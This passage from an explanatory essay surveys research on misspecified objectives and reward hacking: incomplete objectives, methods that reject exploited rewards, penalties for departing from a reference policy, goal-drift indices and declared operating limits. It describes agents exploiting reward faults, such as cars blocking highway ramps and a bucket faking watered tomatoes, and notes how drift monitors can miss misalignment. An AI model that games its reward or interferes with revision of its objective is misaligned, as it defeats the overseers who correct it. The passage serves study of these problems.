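A person can also change the objective itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the conditions are that extreme trade-offs are never worthwhile and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

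Their example is a recommendation service whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, the service might develop as follows.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
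|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The objective is useful until all four amounts reach 5, and harmful afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the objective regularly can keep the service in the useful range. At each revision, the person chooses the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. In this example, an attribute at level s adds 1/(2s) per unit of the resource limit. At the start, that is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right pair for the objective. At 5, all four give 0.1 and the person should stop the system. If revenue and engagement have already reached 7, the person should switch the objective to diversity and well-being.

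This guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as needed to raise a mentioned one. Without that assumption, the system might destroy well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the best guaranteed result is zero, which is achieved by switching the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and it must not interfere with the revisions.

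The most demanding assumption is that the person can see all the attributes and knows which currently matter most. In the same example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. A manager who reviews the objective every week but sees only revenue and engagement would have no reason to change it.

### Judging new experience by earlier values

Human review is slow, so some methods compare a system with an earlier version of itself. Modification-Considering Value Learning does this each time the system is about to learn from a surprising reward (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*). The system first learns R̂ and Q̂ from clean data, in which nothing exploits a fault in the reward. R̂ predicts the immediate reward, and Q̂ predicts the total reward from a given point onwards.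 When a new reward differs enough from the prediction, the method takes three steps.

1. It trains one copy of the system with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
2. It simulates both copies and scores their behaviour with the current predictions, which stay frozen during the comparison: R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ·R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ·Q̂(sₙ, aₙ).
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

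In one test, an agent learns to push a box up. The researchers then add a square that gives 5 points but leads the agent to push the box down. As with the depot rule, the new option earns reward without producing the intended result. An ordinary agent exploits the square, while an agent using the method rejects the experience and keeps pushing the box up. Across four grid games and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

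Without the clean data, the method did no better than ordinary training in the box game, although 300 steps of clean training were enough in every run. In another game, where a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. That simulator is itself an outside reference point. The extra comparisons made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

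The predictions are frozen only during each comparison, then keep changing as the system learns. Opryshko and colleagues show why this matters with a version that compares the agent before and after a single training step. This version did not reliably prevent exploitation, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its predictions already favoured the new behaviour. Their guarantee also covers only one experience at a time. If the score is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. A thousand such reductions could add up to 2,000ε.

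Freezing the reward prediction permanently, without any comparisons, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen prediction contained errors.

### Penalising departures from old behaviour

The old behaviour can also serve as a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) developed the approach that Liu and colleagues later extended. In this approach, the written reward correlates with the true one under a reference policy. Among ordinary drivers, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto the highway, which sped up the traffic already on it but meant that drivers on the ramps never arrived.

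Their theorem says that a new policy improves the true reward by at least

(1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

As in the later bound from Liu and colleagues, r is the correlation and G is the gain in written reward, in the same units. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.19, but a correlation of 0.6 allows a loss of up to 0.22. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

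Developers of language models usually penalise only changes in the system's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for also penalising changes in the situations it reaches. A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time hardly changes its actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in four simulated environments, with higher values being better.

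| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These results use the best penalty size in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A company that doesn't know the true reward would have to rely on the size the theorem suggests, which depends on r.

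A penalty can also block good changes. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty size that would favour the best honest policy over both the old policy and the exploit. In three of their four grid games, with one common way of turning learned values into behaviour, no such size existed in any of ten runs because the best honest policy was too far from the old one. They were evaluating a rival to their own method, and they compared finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty.

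The reference policy may no longer be a good one after the environment changes. If the city closes the bridge, a penalty for leaving the old routes discourages the detour the couriers need. The correlation can change too. Suppose r was 0.9 when couriers scanned at the door and is 0.3 under the depot rule. The suggested penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it should more than double, but the company can't know that r has fallen without checking deliveries.

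### A baseline can certify the wrong thing

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure how far a language model moves from its starting point as it repeatedly improves its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the current answers and the initial model's:

GDI = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary.

Each version is compared with the initial model rather than the previous one, because many small changes could otherwise add up unnoticed. The comparison produces an index, and the process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. On 63 coding tasks, the quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 while the index averaged 0.320.

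A low index doesn't rule out harm. On 63 truthfulness tasks the index averaged 0.354, again below the threshold, yet separate checks found 170 violations of the rules for answers, including 91 fabrications. A model that starts with a false belief and keeps repeating it doesn't drift, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may not reveal misalignment already present in the initial model.

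A baseline that was right at first can also become wrong. Suppose the parcel company has an assistant that tells customers "Your parcel has arrived" whenever it finds a scan. This was almost always true under the old rule but is often false under the depot rule. An assistant that keeps saying it has zero drift from the baseline, while one that learns to say "Your parcel is in the van" looks worse because it has drifted.

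### Declared limits

A company can write down the conditions in which it trusts the objective, instead of storing old behaviour. Engineers do this for automated driving. Standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions in which its designers intended it to work, which can include weather, location, time of day and road features. The standard also distinguishes systems that prompt a person to take over when they leave the domain from systems that must reach a safe state by themselves, for example by stopping at the roadside.

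UN Regulation No. 157 puts such limits into law for cars that keep their lane automatically. The original version, in force from 2021, allowed automatic lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the conditions no longer hold, the car asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

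The parcel company's list might include "couriers scan parcels only at the customer's door" and "vans can use the bridge". These conditions can be checked without labels or the system's score. A manager planning the depot rule could consult the list and see, before the rule took effect, that the objective needed revision. Mentors and baselines usually can't help until the system encounters the changed environment.

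The company also needs to know what to do when a condition fails. A car can stop at the roadside, but parcels still have to go out, so someone must be ready to plan the routes by hand. Adding conditions to the list would catch more harmful changes but also interrupt the service for more harmless ones. A list that describes one vehicle's surroundings can also omit conditions that affect a whole fleet, such as the San Francisco power cut that left many Waymo cars waiting for help at once.

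### Should a deployed system keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixing a system's behaviour at release is often a mistake. They think a system should keep learning from its reward if the reward is still reliable and the environment is too complex for any fixed policy to stay good. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback and update it every 1.5 to 2 hours. After this kind of training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which has learned from live results since 2021 and added over $30 million to annual revenue.

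These are good arguments against leaving a broken strategy in place, but a system that keeps learning from an outdated objective will do more harm. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to rewards that people can trust, but their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and revenue, which are much the same measures that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to illustrate an incomplete objective.

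Continual updating can also lower the standard by which updates are judged. Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers true quality by no more than 0.5% compared with the previous version. After 100 updates that each lower it by 0.5%, quality is down by 39%, although every update passed. At one update every two hours, that takes a little over eight days. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline, but the original may no longer be a good standard if the environment has changed.

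Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed systems aren't safe either, since they get worse as the world changes or depend on people to intervene. They recommend continuous testing and a fallback policy for unexpected behaviour. These measures protect against an outdated objective only if the tests measure something other than the reward. The parcel company could let the dispatch system learn every night and still judge it by phone calls to customers. The company would have to keep the results out of the reward, because a system rewarded for them could learn to favour customers who answer their phones.
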